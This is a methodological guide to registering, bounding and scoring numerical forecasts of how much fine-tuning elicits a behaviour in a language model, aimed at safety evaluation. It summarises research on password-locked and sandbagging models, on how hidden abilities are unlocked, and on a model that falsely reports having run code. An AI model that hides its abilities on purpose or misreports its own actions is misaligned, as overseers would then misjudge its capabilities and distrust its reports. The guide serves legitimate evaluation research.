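# Pre-registering and scoring numerical forecasts of fine-tuning cost

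## What a forecast of fine-tuning cost is, and why it is made in advance

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of a task or behaviour. This training adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training changes) until the model does the task or shows the behaviour. Fine-tuning cost is the smallest amount of this further training that suffices, measured in examples or computing power. A forecast of fine-tuning cost is a numerical estimate of that amount, made before anyone has run the training and ideally for a model larger than any the forecaster has experimented on.

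Fine-tuning can be short because the model has already learned most of what it needs in earlier training. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this effect by training models on Python code, some from scratch and some after training on ordinary text. One small model trained on text first needed 300,000 characters of Python to do as well as a from-scratch model trained on roughly a thousand times as much. The advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. They tested only Python, with settings tuned for ordinary text, so the thousandfold figure shouldn't be generalized far.

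### Learning curves, thresholds and recipes

A learning curve shows performance against the amount of training data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define its value at each size n as the mean error on unseen data after training separately on many training sets of that size. They distinguish it from the training curve, which tracks a single run. Every point on a learning curve therefore requires at least one complete training run, and a good curve requires several per point. Many of the curves in their review look like power laws or exponentials, but in some, more data makes performance worse, and they conclude that no universal formula fits.

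Fine-tuned language models also vary widely in how their accuracy improves with more training data. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from law, medicine and other fields, using seven training set sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved at first and then rose sharply. Matching human performance took anywhere from a few dozen examples to thousands, and the model's score before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how many.

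Getting a single cost from such a curve requires a threshold, the score on a named test at which the behaviour counts as acquired. The cost n* is the smallest number of examples at which the model reaches the threshold, and C* is the smallest amount of compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in the training. *SFT-TA* (2025) fine-tuned language-model agents for thematic analysis, the sorting of qualitative material into themes, on 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples. Chance was a win rate of 0.50, and the threshold for reliability was 0.70. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples, after which the curve levelled off. If the agents first reached 0.70 at 300 examples, n* would be above 200 and no higher than 300, since the experiment has no run in between. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 may well reduce n* without any change in the agents.

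The recipe, which is everything that stays fixed in training, matters as much: the method, the data source, the search over settings such as the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fresh examples lowered the loss (the usual measure of a model's prediction error) while repeated passes did not. In all 12 curves with larger datasets, four passes did worse than the best run with one or two. Nobody could check a number of examples given without a recipe, so it is not really a cost.

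### Scaling laws

A full learning curve on a very large model is expensive, so forecasters fit a formula to cheap runs and extend it. A scaling law is a formula of this kind, relating loss or performance to model size, data or compute. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 of them describe the trend with a power law. One widely used version is

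$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the researcher picks the five constants so that the curve passes close to the runs.

A forecaster who wants a cost has to run this backwards. Set L to a threshold loss $L_0$ and solve for the data:

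$$D = \left(\frac{B}{L_0 - E - A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Small errors in the fit become larger errors in the forecast cost. If β is 0.3, estimating the denominator at half its true value makes the forecast about ten times too high, and the denominator is easy to get wrong when the threshold is close to the floor.

Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how many factors of ten one can extrapolate such a law and still trust it. They describe a well-known disagreement about pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that data should grow more slowly than model size, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule and to which parameters each group had counted.

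### Why the cost matters for safety

Developers check a new model for dangerous behaviour largely by prompting it and reading the responses. If they find none, they still don't know how much fine-tuning it would take to produce the behaviour. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that two models can score the same on a task when one has a latent ability, which it has but doesn't express, and the other lacks the ability. Bringing out the latent ability may take so little data and compute that people with few resources could do it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that researchers have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release.

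Some of the measured costs are very low. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, took a few hundred. They found that many passes over these small sets worked best, whereas the rule for larger sets is two passes, which is another reason to state the recipe. The models had the abilities by design, so these are the costs of unlocking an existing ability. *Bits That Count* reports that teaching a new capability takes orders of magnitude more information than bringing out an existing one, for which one example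 is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures cost by the number of parameters trained, and reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could make up as much as half of a pretrained model's shortfall in performance.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also looked at behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), sometimes reports having run code that it has not run. The researchers fine-tuned it towards that behaviour and, separately, towards lashing out at users and towards recommending hard drugs. A large search over prompts had never triggered either of the last two. When they trained only 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the fully trained level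 on fabricated code execution and 0% on the other two. When they trained all the parameters, this difference disappeared. Fine-tuning can therefore measure how far a model is from a behaviour, but only with a training recipe that preserves such differences.

The most direct way to learn the fine-tuning cost for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is to train it towards the behaviour and measure how much training that takes. Researchers may be unwilling to do this because a successful experiment produces a dangerous model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, argue for predicting misalignment from the training data for a similar reason, because a developer can then change the data before any misaligned model exists. However, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did train OpenAI's own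 open model towards dangerous domains to estimate the worst case, and withheld the resulting weights.

The alternative is to measure harmless stand-ins on small open models, then extrapolate from small models to large ones and from the harmless behaviour to the dangerous one. The second extrapolation can fail without anyone noticing. Kane and colleagues trained Gemma3-27b-it, another open model, to answer English questions in modern Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. Each behaviour took at least 25% of the trainable parameters to learn well, while expressions of emotional distress, to which this model already tends, took 5%. A forecast for distress based on the bird result would have been several times too high. For a dangerous behaviour, an overestimate is worse than an underestimate because it makes the behaviour seem harder to train than it is.

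### Fits, backtests and registered forecasts

Papers on scaling use the word "predict" loosely. Sometimes it means only a fit, which is a formula drawn through results the researcher already has. A backtest is more demanding, because the researcher fits the formula to some of the existing results and checks it against the rest. For a registered forecast, the researcher enters the prediction in a public or verifiable time-stamped record before the result exists.

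A curve's close fit to the data is weak evidence that it holds outside the data's range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic dataset on which two curves both came within 1% of the best possible fit. When extended to 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real sets of training runs, fits that were at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. These curves describe pretraining, but forecasters read fine-tuning costs off fitted curves in the same way.

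*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a better standard, which is that a useful scaling law predicts held-out runs at the scale where people make decisions. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, show why fit and backtest results should be reported separately. They predicted how often the largest model in the Pythia family would solve grade-school maths problems, using only models in the family that took less compute to train. A formula with separate terms for parameters and data fitted the known results more closely than a formula with compute alone, but it did not predict the largest model's results significantly better. Chen and colleagues also ran a backtest, in which they held out the five most capable of 17 models. They predicted whether fine-tuning on given data would make a failure such as sycophancy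 more common, which is a yes-or-no outcome rather than a cost.

Backtests can still make a method look better than it is, because the researcher can look at the held-out results. Suppose a researcher measures small models and forecasts that a large one will need 400 examples to reach 70% on some test, with two passes over the data. The large model actually needs 3,200, eight times the forecast. The researcher then tries other choices. A second formula, which fitted the small models about as well, gives 3,000. At a threshold of 60%, the original formula gives 300 and the large model needed 330. With eight passes instead of two, the large model reaches 70% after 450 examples, close to the original forecast. Each of these choices can be defended and would produce a respectable graph, so a reader who sees only the published version can't tell that the method failed.

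*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) discusses predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model can be right nearly 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts, because few posts do and "no" is nearly always correct. On the same dataset, the model explains only about 35% of the variation in how many re-posts each post gets. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and drop the second.

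*On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that people can form a hypothesis after seeing the results without realising it, for instance through hindsight bias, and end up overconfident. The remedy it discusses is registration, which can be quite simple. Before collecting the data for *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, the researchers wrote a predicted value of 0.435 ± 0.03 into a file. They kept the file's time stamp and its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Because the record is in the project's own repository, outsiders have to trust the team somewhat more than they would with a third-party registry.

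### Intervals and scores

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as an 80% probability of between 150 and 2,500 examples. A central 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. A single number such as "400 examples" will almost always miss, and it doesn't show how large a miss should be surprising. Equally good fits can give very different forecasts, so intervals that reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about costs will often be very wide.

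It takes many outcomes to tell whether 80% was the right label for a forecaster's intervals. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and for good 80% intervals it should be near 80%. But coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could answer "between one example and a billion" eight times out of ten, and the other two times give a range that is sure to miss. Coverage would be exactly 80%, but the forecasts would be uninformative.

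Proper scoring rules deal with this by giving forecasters the best expected score when they report what they actually believe. For an interval, such a rule penalizes width as well as missing the outcome. The Brier score, which Chen and colleagues use, is the equivalent for yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and their best method scored 0.134. Comparing these two scores slightly overstates how well the method did, because only about 22% of the outcomes were "yes" and a constant answer of 22% would have scored about 0.17.

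### Five questions for every case

1. Is the quantity a cost? It should be a number of examples or an amount of compute needed to reach a threshold. A predicted loss at a fixed data budget does not count, even if someone could convert it.
2. Is there an interval, with a probability attached?
3. Did anyone register the forecast before the result existed? A backtest gets a "no" here, however careful it was.
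4. Was the target larger than every model behind the forecast?
5. Did anyone score the forecast against the outcome once it arrived?

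## How to write the forecast down

A good registration lets a stranger compare the forecast with the result and decide whether it came true, without asking the forecaster what it meant. "About 600 examples" is too vague for this, so before the result exists the forecaster should fix:

1. the base model, by name, or a class of models defined tightly enough that nobody can argue about which release counts
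2. the recipe, including how many combinations of settings the experimenters will try
3. the data source, meaning who or what writes the examples
4. the test and the threshold on it
5. the grid of data sizes on which the experimenters will train
6. the largest size they will try before giving up
7. the number of seeds (repeat runs that differ only in random choices, such as the order of the examples) and how to combine them
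8. who will run the training and report the outcome
9. the deadline
10. what happens to the forecast if the developer never releases the model

### Choices that change the answer

The search budget in item 2 is easy to leave out. Settings such as the learning rate can greatly affect a run, so experimenters try several combinations and keep the best. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to pretraining runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law with 4 combinations per model size, got an imprecise one with 64, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, trying too few combinations overstates the fine-tuning cost of small models and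 hardly affects that of large ones. The trend through the small models then falls too steeply, and the forecast for the large model comes out too low.

The source of the training data can determine whether any amount of fine-tuning reaches the target performance. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when given a password, then tried to recover the ability to explain mistakes in code without it. Training on reference explanations never brought the models back to the level they showed with the password, but training on answers from a model that was already good at the task brought them very close. Examples from a weaker model often left performance well short, however many the researchers used.

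The choice of threshold matters just as much. In *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026), a small model learned to recognise household activities from a larger model's worked examples. Its score rose from 10.81% to 29.45% with one recorded session of data and levelled off at about 49% with four. Reaching 25% therefore takes at most one session and reaching 45% takes at most four, but the small model never matched the larger model's score at any size tested. A forecaster can register a forecast for each of several thresholds, as Je and Raffel did in their tests with seven targets from 40% to 95%, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one later.

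The forecast might also specify what the model must still be able to do, since it is probably not about a model that has acquired a dangerous behaviour but can no longer follow instructions. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports one case in which a model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two passes over the data to 0.34 after eight.

The registration needs a rule for combining results across seeds, such as "the median of five seeds reaches the threshold", because the choice of seed can affect the result more than anything else does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed affected the fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or recipe did. Across three seeds, the share of responses that lacked the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, yet the model reasoned in Greek,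 as intended, every time, so some behaviours are evidently much noisier than others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation of just over 4 percentage points (a variance of 18.22) across five seeds on one standard language task. If doubling the data adds 4 points on such a task, a seed that scores one standard deviation below average doubles the apparent cost.

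The rule also has to cover curves that go down before they go up. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted a model for measuring ultrasound images to a cheaper device, and fine-tuning on two images made the model significantly worse. If a curve crosses the threshold at 100 examples, drops below it at 200 and crosses again at 400, one reader will say the cost is 100 and another will say 400. This report defines the cost as the smallest number of examples that works, which here is 100. A forecaster who wants the other reading should say so.

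The test has to measure the quantity that the forecast is about, and even a careful registration can get this wrong. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* registered 0.435 as the setting beyond which networks of language models should stop settling on wrong answers. The theory described where the networks eventually end up, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds. When the researchers simulated eight rounds under the theory's own assumptions, the change came at 0.63. The prediction also failed for a bigger reason, but the registered test could not have confirmed 0.435 even if the theory had been right.

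### Why n* is an upper bound

Once every item on the list is fixed, n* is a definite number. People will want to read it more broadly, as in "this model is 600 examples away from the behaviour", and for that purpose it is only an upper bound. If a model reaches the threshold with 600 examples under one recipe, then 600 are enough. It doesn't follow that 60 would be too few under a recipe that nobody has tried. Writing n*(r) for the cost under recipe r, the cost to someone who is free to choose the recipe is

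$$n^*_{\text{best}} = \min_r \, n^*(r)$$

and every new experiment either lowers the best known value or leaves it where it was.

Results can differ greatly between training recipes. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), training on examples recovered a hidden ability within about 100 steps, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, did not recover it. Anyone who had tried only reinforcement learning would have reported that the ability could not be recovered.

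The search for better recipes also has no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort an evaluation should make. It suggests matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, which is a sensible basis for choosing the search budget in item 2.

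A forecaster can register both the cost under a named recipe, which an experimenter can check directly, and the lowest cost that anyone will have published by the deadline. The second number should be lower, and it is harder to predict because it depends on how hard people try to reduce the cost. It is also closer to what matters for safety. A forecaster who confuses the two can explain away almost any result.

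### Why the interval must be wide

Running a scaling law backwards magnifies errors, and for a single model it's easy to work out by how much. The term for model size is then constant and can be absorbed into the floor E, which leaves

$$L(n) = E + B\,n^{-b}$$

where n is the number of examples and b plays the part of β. At a threshold loss L*, the cost is

$$n^* = \left(\frac{B}{L^* - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

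The excess loss, L* − E, is the distance between the threshold and the floor. If it is off by some factor, n* is off by that factor raised to the power 1/b. If b is 0.2, the power is 5, so a 10% error in the excess loss changes n* by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. A 30% error changes it by a factor of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7.

A small error in the floor can cause a 30% error in the excess loss. If the threshold is 1.10 and the forecaster estimates the floor at 1.00 when it is really 0.97, the floor is off by only 3%. But the true excess loss is 0.13, not the estimated 0.10, and the forecast is 3.7 times too high.

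Floors are hard to estimate. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws of the same form, each to a different sample of 128 runs. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied greatly. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the same inverse formula and use it to calculate that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, or 32 times as many examples when b is 0.2. They also note that new data or a new training procedure can change both the floor and the slope.

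Errors in b matter too, and they matter more when the forecast number of examples is large. If b is 0.18 instead of 0.20 and everything else stays the same, a forecast of 1,000 examples should have been about 2,150, and a forecast of 100,000 should have been about 360,000. In a real fit, errors in B and b partly cancel within the range of the data, but not outside it.

Most registered thresholds will be accuracies, so the forecaster needs a second curve to convert loss into accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this two-step method on pretrained models. The loss-to-accuracy curve fitted well, but when the researchers held out enough of the larger models, the forecasts for those models were poor because small errors in predicted loss caused large errors in predicted accuracy.

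### An invented example

All the measurements in this example are invented. A forecaster fine-tunes three models from one family, with one seed each, and finds these costs:

| Parameters | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4,000 |
| 3 billion | 2,500 |
| 8 billion | 1,600 |

The forecaster must predict how many examples a 70-billion-parameter model will need. It is plausible that this number falls as models grow. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) gives conditions under which more pretraining provably reduces the number of examples needed for a new task, with supporting experiments on image models and on adding vision to language models. But the theory doesn't give how steeply the number falls for this task, so the forecaster has to estimate it.

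Plotting the logarithm of the cost against the logarithm of the model size and drawing the best straight line gives

$$\log_{10} n^* = 3.604 - 0.440\,\log_{10} N$$

with N in billions of parameters. At N = 70 this comes to 2.79, or about 620 examples.

Next comes the interval. The standard formula for a new point on a fitted line is

$$\log_{10} n^* = 2.79 \pm k\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{(x_{70} - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

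Here x is the logarithm of model size, x̄ is its average over the three models, s is the typical scatter of results around the line, and k depends on the chosen probability. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new result itself, the 1/3 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on fitting straight lines, stresses that an interval for a new result is wider than one for the average result, and that the formula relies heavily on the errors being normally distributed.

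The last term is 4.70 in this case, because 70 billion is so far from the models tested. The whole square root is 2.46.

The three points lie almost exactly on the line, with a scatter of only 0.005. Setting s to this value and k to 3.08, the large multiplier statisticians prescribe for so few points, gives an 80% interval of 567 to 675 examples. This interval is too narrow to believe, because three points that happened to line up can't justify predicting to within 10% how many examples a model almost nine times larger than any tested would need.

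Suppose the forecaster also knows from repeated runs on similar tasks that changing the seed typically moves the cost by 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.4. With s at 0.15 and k at 1.28, the ordinary value for an 80% interval when the scatter is known, the forecast can be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. The interval is about 210 to 1,800, which the forecaster can sensibly round outwards to 200 to 2,000. (With that much noise, three points would line up this neatly only about 3% of the time, so the invented data are tidier than real data would be.)

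Most of the width comes from uncertainty in the slope, so estimating the slope more precisely would narrow the interval. Running four seeds at each small size would bring it to roughly 320 to 1,200. Replacing the 8-billion model with a 30-billion one that fell on the same line would give a similar interval, 300 to 1,300. More data won't always help this much. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) puts 95% prediction intervals on benchmark scores using two public leaderboards, and their width came mainly from variation in the scores themselves, with little from errors in the fit.

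Even the interval of 200 to 2,000 assumes that the straight line is right, and three points can't establish that. The cost might level off at 1,500, or it might fall sharply once a model is large enough to almost show the behaviour before fine-tuning. In Case 1, a poor choice of formula led to the ImageNet misestimates.

The interval also depends on the recipe staying the same. A learning rate that suits an 8-billion-parameter model may not suit a 70-billion one, and whoever runs the large model may change the batch size or the number of passes to fit it on their hardware.

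The largest omission is probably the model family. A frontier model will have different training data and often a different architecture, and even its size may be ambiguous. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) forecasts the training of the Marin Hero Run, a public model that has about 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time. On the invented line, a model with 535 billion parameters would need about 250 fine-tuning examples, and one with 23 billion would need about 1,000. Item 1 on the list should specify which count to use. A change of population was also the bigger reason the prediction of 0.435 failed. The researchers had measured one of their inputs on one set of claims, and it did not carry over to the claims in the experiment.

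No formula gives the exact amount to widen the interval in case these assumptions fail, but the forecaster can roughly estimate the effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that one of them fails badly, and that the interval would then contain the outcome only 30% of the time, instead of 80%. The overall probability is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30, or about 68%. To report this accurately, the forecaster can either call it a 68% interval or widen it until the overall probability is 80%.

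### Costs outside the tested range

Because experimenters train on a grid of sizes, they learn only the range in which n* lies. Statisticians call such an outcome censored. If the grid jumps from 1,600 to 3,200 and the model first passes at 3,200, a forecast whose interval ends at 2,000 can't be judged, because n* could be on either side of 2,000. The simplest fix is to put both ends of the interval on the grid. The forecast "more than 200 and no more than 2,000" is then correct if the model first passes at a tested size above 200 and no larger than 2,000.

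At the low end, the model may pass with the smallest training set tested, as happened with Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. On every task except the multiple-choice test MMLU, training on 512 demonstrations did little better than training on 4. For most thresholds below the level where the curve flattened, the result is therefore "4 or fewer", and a forecaster can't estimate a trend from three models whose results are all "4 or fewer".

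Later measurements differ. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that a single correct demonstration fully restored performance on the same task in all the models they had trained to underperform, including two with 70 billion parameters. They warn that such models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for strategic reasons. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, recovered little by fine-tuning locked Mistral models, and their results varied widely over five trials. They recovered more with existing methods by using information about which internal components change when a model underperforms, so the method accounted for part of the shortfall. How the ability was hidden also matters. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and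 colleagues, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning.

If a handful of examples might be enough, the grid should start at one example. It may be better to forecast compute in that case, since one example can take many training steps or few. The forecaster should also give a probability that the model passes with no fine-tuning, because a frontier model may show the behaviour when prompted, and a logarithmic scale cannot include zero.

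At the high end, the model may never pass. In the ultrasound study, fine-tuning did not significantly improve the model with any of the training sets, the largest of which had 27 images. In the formula above, a threshold below the floor E has no n*, and Case 5 covers such ceilings. However, an experiment can only show that the model had not reached the threshold by the largest size tried, not that the threshold is unreachable. The list needs item 6 because a tester could otherwise stop at 5,000 examples and announce that the behaviour is out of reach.

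The forecaster should register a probability of "not reached", meaning that the model misses the target even with the largest training set tested. This probability counts towards the upper tail of the forecast. Suppose the largest set has 100,000 examples and the forecaster's central 80% interval runs from 200 to 2,000. The probability above the interval is 10%, so a forecaster who gives "not reached" a 5% chance has another 5% left for costs between 2,000 and 100,000. A 15% chance of "not reached" exceeds that 10%, so the interval has no numerical upper end within the tested range, and the forecaster has to write "from 200 to not reached". Without the 15%, the forecast would only cover the cost if the model reaches the target.

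### Conditional forecasts

A forecast about a future model is nearly always conditional. Someone has to release the model or give access to it, and someone has to pay for the training. The forecaster should write these conditions down and say that the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong, if they aren't met by the deadline. For the invented example, the core of the registration could read:

> If a non-sparse model from this family with 60 to 80 billion parameters is available for fine-tuning by 31 December 2027, and the named team runs the attached recipe on it by 30 June 2028, there is an 80% chance that it will need 201 to 2,000 examples to reach the target. There is a 10% chance that it will need 200 or fewer, including a 2% chance that it will need none. There is a 10% chance that it will need more than 2,000, including a 5% chance that 100,000 will not be enough. If either condition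 fails, the forecast is void.

Li and Liu's forecast shows why such a clause is needed. On 25 August 2026, when the Marin Hero Run was under 4% complete, they froze a prediction of its loss through to completion. They checked the early part against new results, but the run was listed as crashed at 14.61% in its public log, so the prediction for the finished model went untested. Without a rule for unfinished runs, a supporter could count the forecast as a success based on the early results, while a critic could count it as a failure.

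Conditions can also bias the outcome. If developers release only the models they found hard to train towards dangerous behaviour, the released models will have higher fine-tuning costs than the rest. A forecast conditional on release therefore applies only to the released models. The choice of reporter can also bias the outcome, because a developer who is free to publish or not may publish only reassuring results. It's better to name a team that commits to reporting whatever it finds.

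Forecasters can also decide in advance what they will conclude from particular results. Before testing language models on electricity prices, *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) specified what the report would have to say under certain results. For example, if most of an improvement came from periods in which the models had no market notices to read, the report had to say that the improvement could not be attributed to the notices.

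### Time stamps

A written forecast is useful only if other people can verify when the forecaster wrote it. The strongest option is a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, where a third party records the date and keeps the text. Li and Liu used a commit to a public code repository, which is nearly as good if an outside host recorded when it arrived. The outside record is necessary because the author can set the commit's own date to anything.

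If the forecast is sensitive, the forecaster can publish only its hash and reveal the text later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches. A very short forecast needs random characters added to the file, since otherwise a reader could hash every number from 1 to 100,000 and find the one that matches. A forecaster could also cheat by publishing the hashes of twenty different forecasts and later revealing only the one that came true. Forecasters can rule this out by listing all their hashes in one place and promising to reveal every forecast by the deadline.

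A hash that stays on the forecaster's own machine proves much less than a publicly dated one. The electricity team froze and hashed their protocol on 13 October 2026, before fitting any forecasting model, but they acknowledge that the evidence for this is only local. All five price spikes in their test period had already happened, and the prices were public, so readers have to take the team's word that nobody looked at them. A frontier model that doesn't exist yet has no results to look at, so a public date on the forecast is enough.

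## How to score the forecast

The registration should also name the formula that will score the forecast against the outcome. Different formulas can rank the same forecasters differently, so a forecaster who picks one after seeing the result can often find one that gives them a better score. The best number to submit also depends on the formula, so forecasters need to know it in advance.

### Single-number forecasts

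When the forecast is a single number, the simplest measure is the log error:

$$e = \log_{10}\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{outcome}}$$

A forecast ten times too high has a log error of +1, and one ten times too low has a log error of −1. This suits fine-tuning costs, which range from one example to many thousands and which forecasters tend to miss by a factor, not by a fixed number of examples. Here are five invented forecasts:

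| Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | +0.30 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | −0.30 |
| 800 | 200 | +0.60 |
| 2,400 | 3,000 | −0.10 |
| 6,000 | 300 | +1.30 |

The mean of the signed errors measures bias. Here it is +0.36, so on average these forecasts are too high by a factor of 10^0.36, or 2.3. But signed errors can cancel, as they do in the top two rows, so the forecaster also needs the mean absolute error, which ignores the signs. It is 0.52, a factor of 3.3. The median absolute error is 0.30, a factor of 2. The mean is larger mostly because of the last forecast, which was 20 times too high. The median shows how a typical forecast did, and the mean is also useful to readers who worry about occasional very large errors.

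*Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends measuring bias by the median of the log ratio and typical error by "median symmetric accuracy". The second metric is the median factor expressed as a percentage, so a factor of 2 counts as 100% whether the forecast was too high or too low.

Forecasters should register their median, the number they think the cost is equally likely to be above or below, because the median gives the lowest expected absolute log error.

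### Why percentage error favours low forecasts

Ordinary percentage error divides the size of the miss by the outcome. A forecast ten times too high is off by 900%, but a forecast ten times too low is off by only 90%, and no positive forecast can be too low by 100% or more. An uncertain forecaster can therefore lower their expected error by forecasting low.

Percentage error can favor forecasts that are too low. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The sensible forecast is 1,000, but its expected percentage error is 330%, compared with 63% for a forecast of 100 and just under 100% for an absurd forecast of one example. With absolute log error, 1,000 has the best expected score.

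*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast under percentage error is the median of a different distribution, which the forecaster gets by dividing the probability density at each value y by y and rescaling. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that this forecast is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log scale, with an 80% interval of 200 to 2,000, the median is about 630 but the best forecast under percentage error is about 280. With an interval of 60 to 6,000, the median is 600 and the best forecast is about 24, below the bottom of the interval.

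Gneiting also simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true expected value every day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day, and its mean percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. When the error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome, an "optimist" who forecast 5 every day scored best. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for forecasts should either disclose the scoring formula beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the median.

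Percentage error can change rankings in practice too. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with older statistical methods. On one simulated process, a method that repeats last season's values ranked first by percentage error. By a different error measure, a standard statistical model ranked first for every series length from 48 upwards. On another process, every series contained a zero, so percentage error was undefined. Log error is also undefined at zero.

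### The interval score

For an interval running from l to u and an outcome y, the interval score is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{a}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y < l\} + \frac{2}{a}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y > u\}$$

where a is 1 minus the stated probability, and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for missing, and lower is better. For fine-tuning costs, l, u and y should all be base-10 logarithms. For an 80% interval a is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times the distance by which the interval missed.

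Suppose Ana gives an 80% interval of 200 to 2,000 examples, and Ben gives one of 60 to 6,000. Ana's interval spans one factor of ten and Ben's spans two, so their widths on the log scale are 1 and 2. If the outcome is 600, both intervals contain it, and Ana scores 1.0 and Ben 2.0. If the outcome is 6,000, Ben still scores 2.0, because 6,000 is his upper bound. Ana missed by a factor of 3, or 0.477 on the log scale, so she scores 1 + 10 × 0.477, about 5.8. Ana does better than Ben for any outcome between about 160 and 2,520, a range that extends slightly beyond her interval at both ends.

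The score is proper, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. Suppose Ana considers raising her upper end by 0.01 on the log scale, from 2,000 to about 2,050. This adds 0.01 to her score whatever happens, but if the outcome is above the interval, it also reduces her penalty by 0.1, ten times as much. Raising the upper end therefore improves her expected score if she thinks the chance of such an outcome is above 10%, and lowering it does if she thinks the chance is below 10%. So her best upper end is the value she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. By the same argument, her best lower end is the value she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. In general, the multiplier 2/a leaves a probability of a/2 on each side, as a central interval requires.

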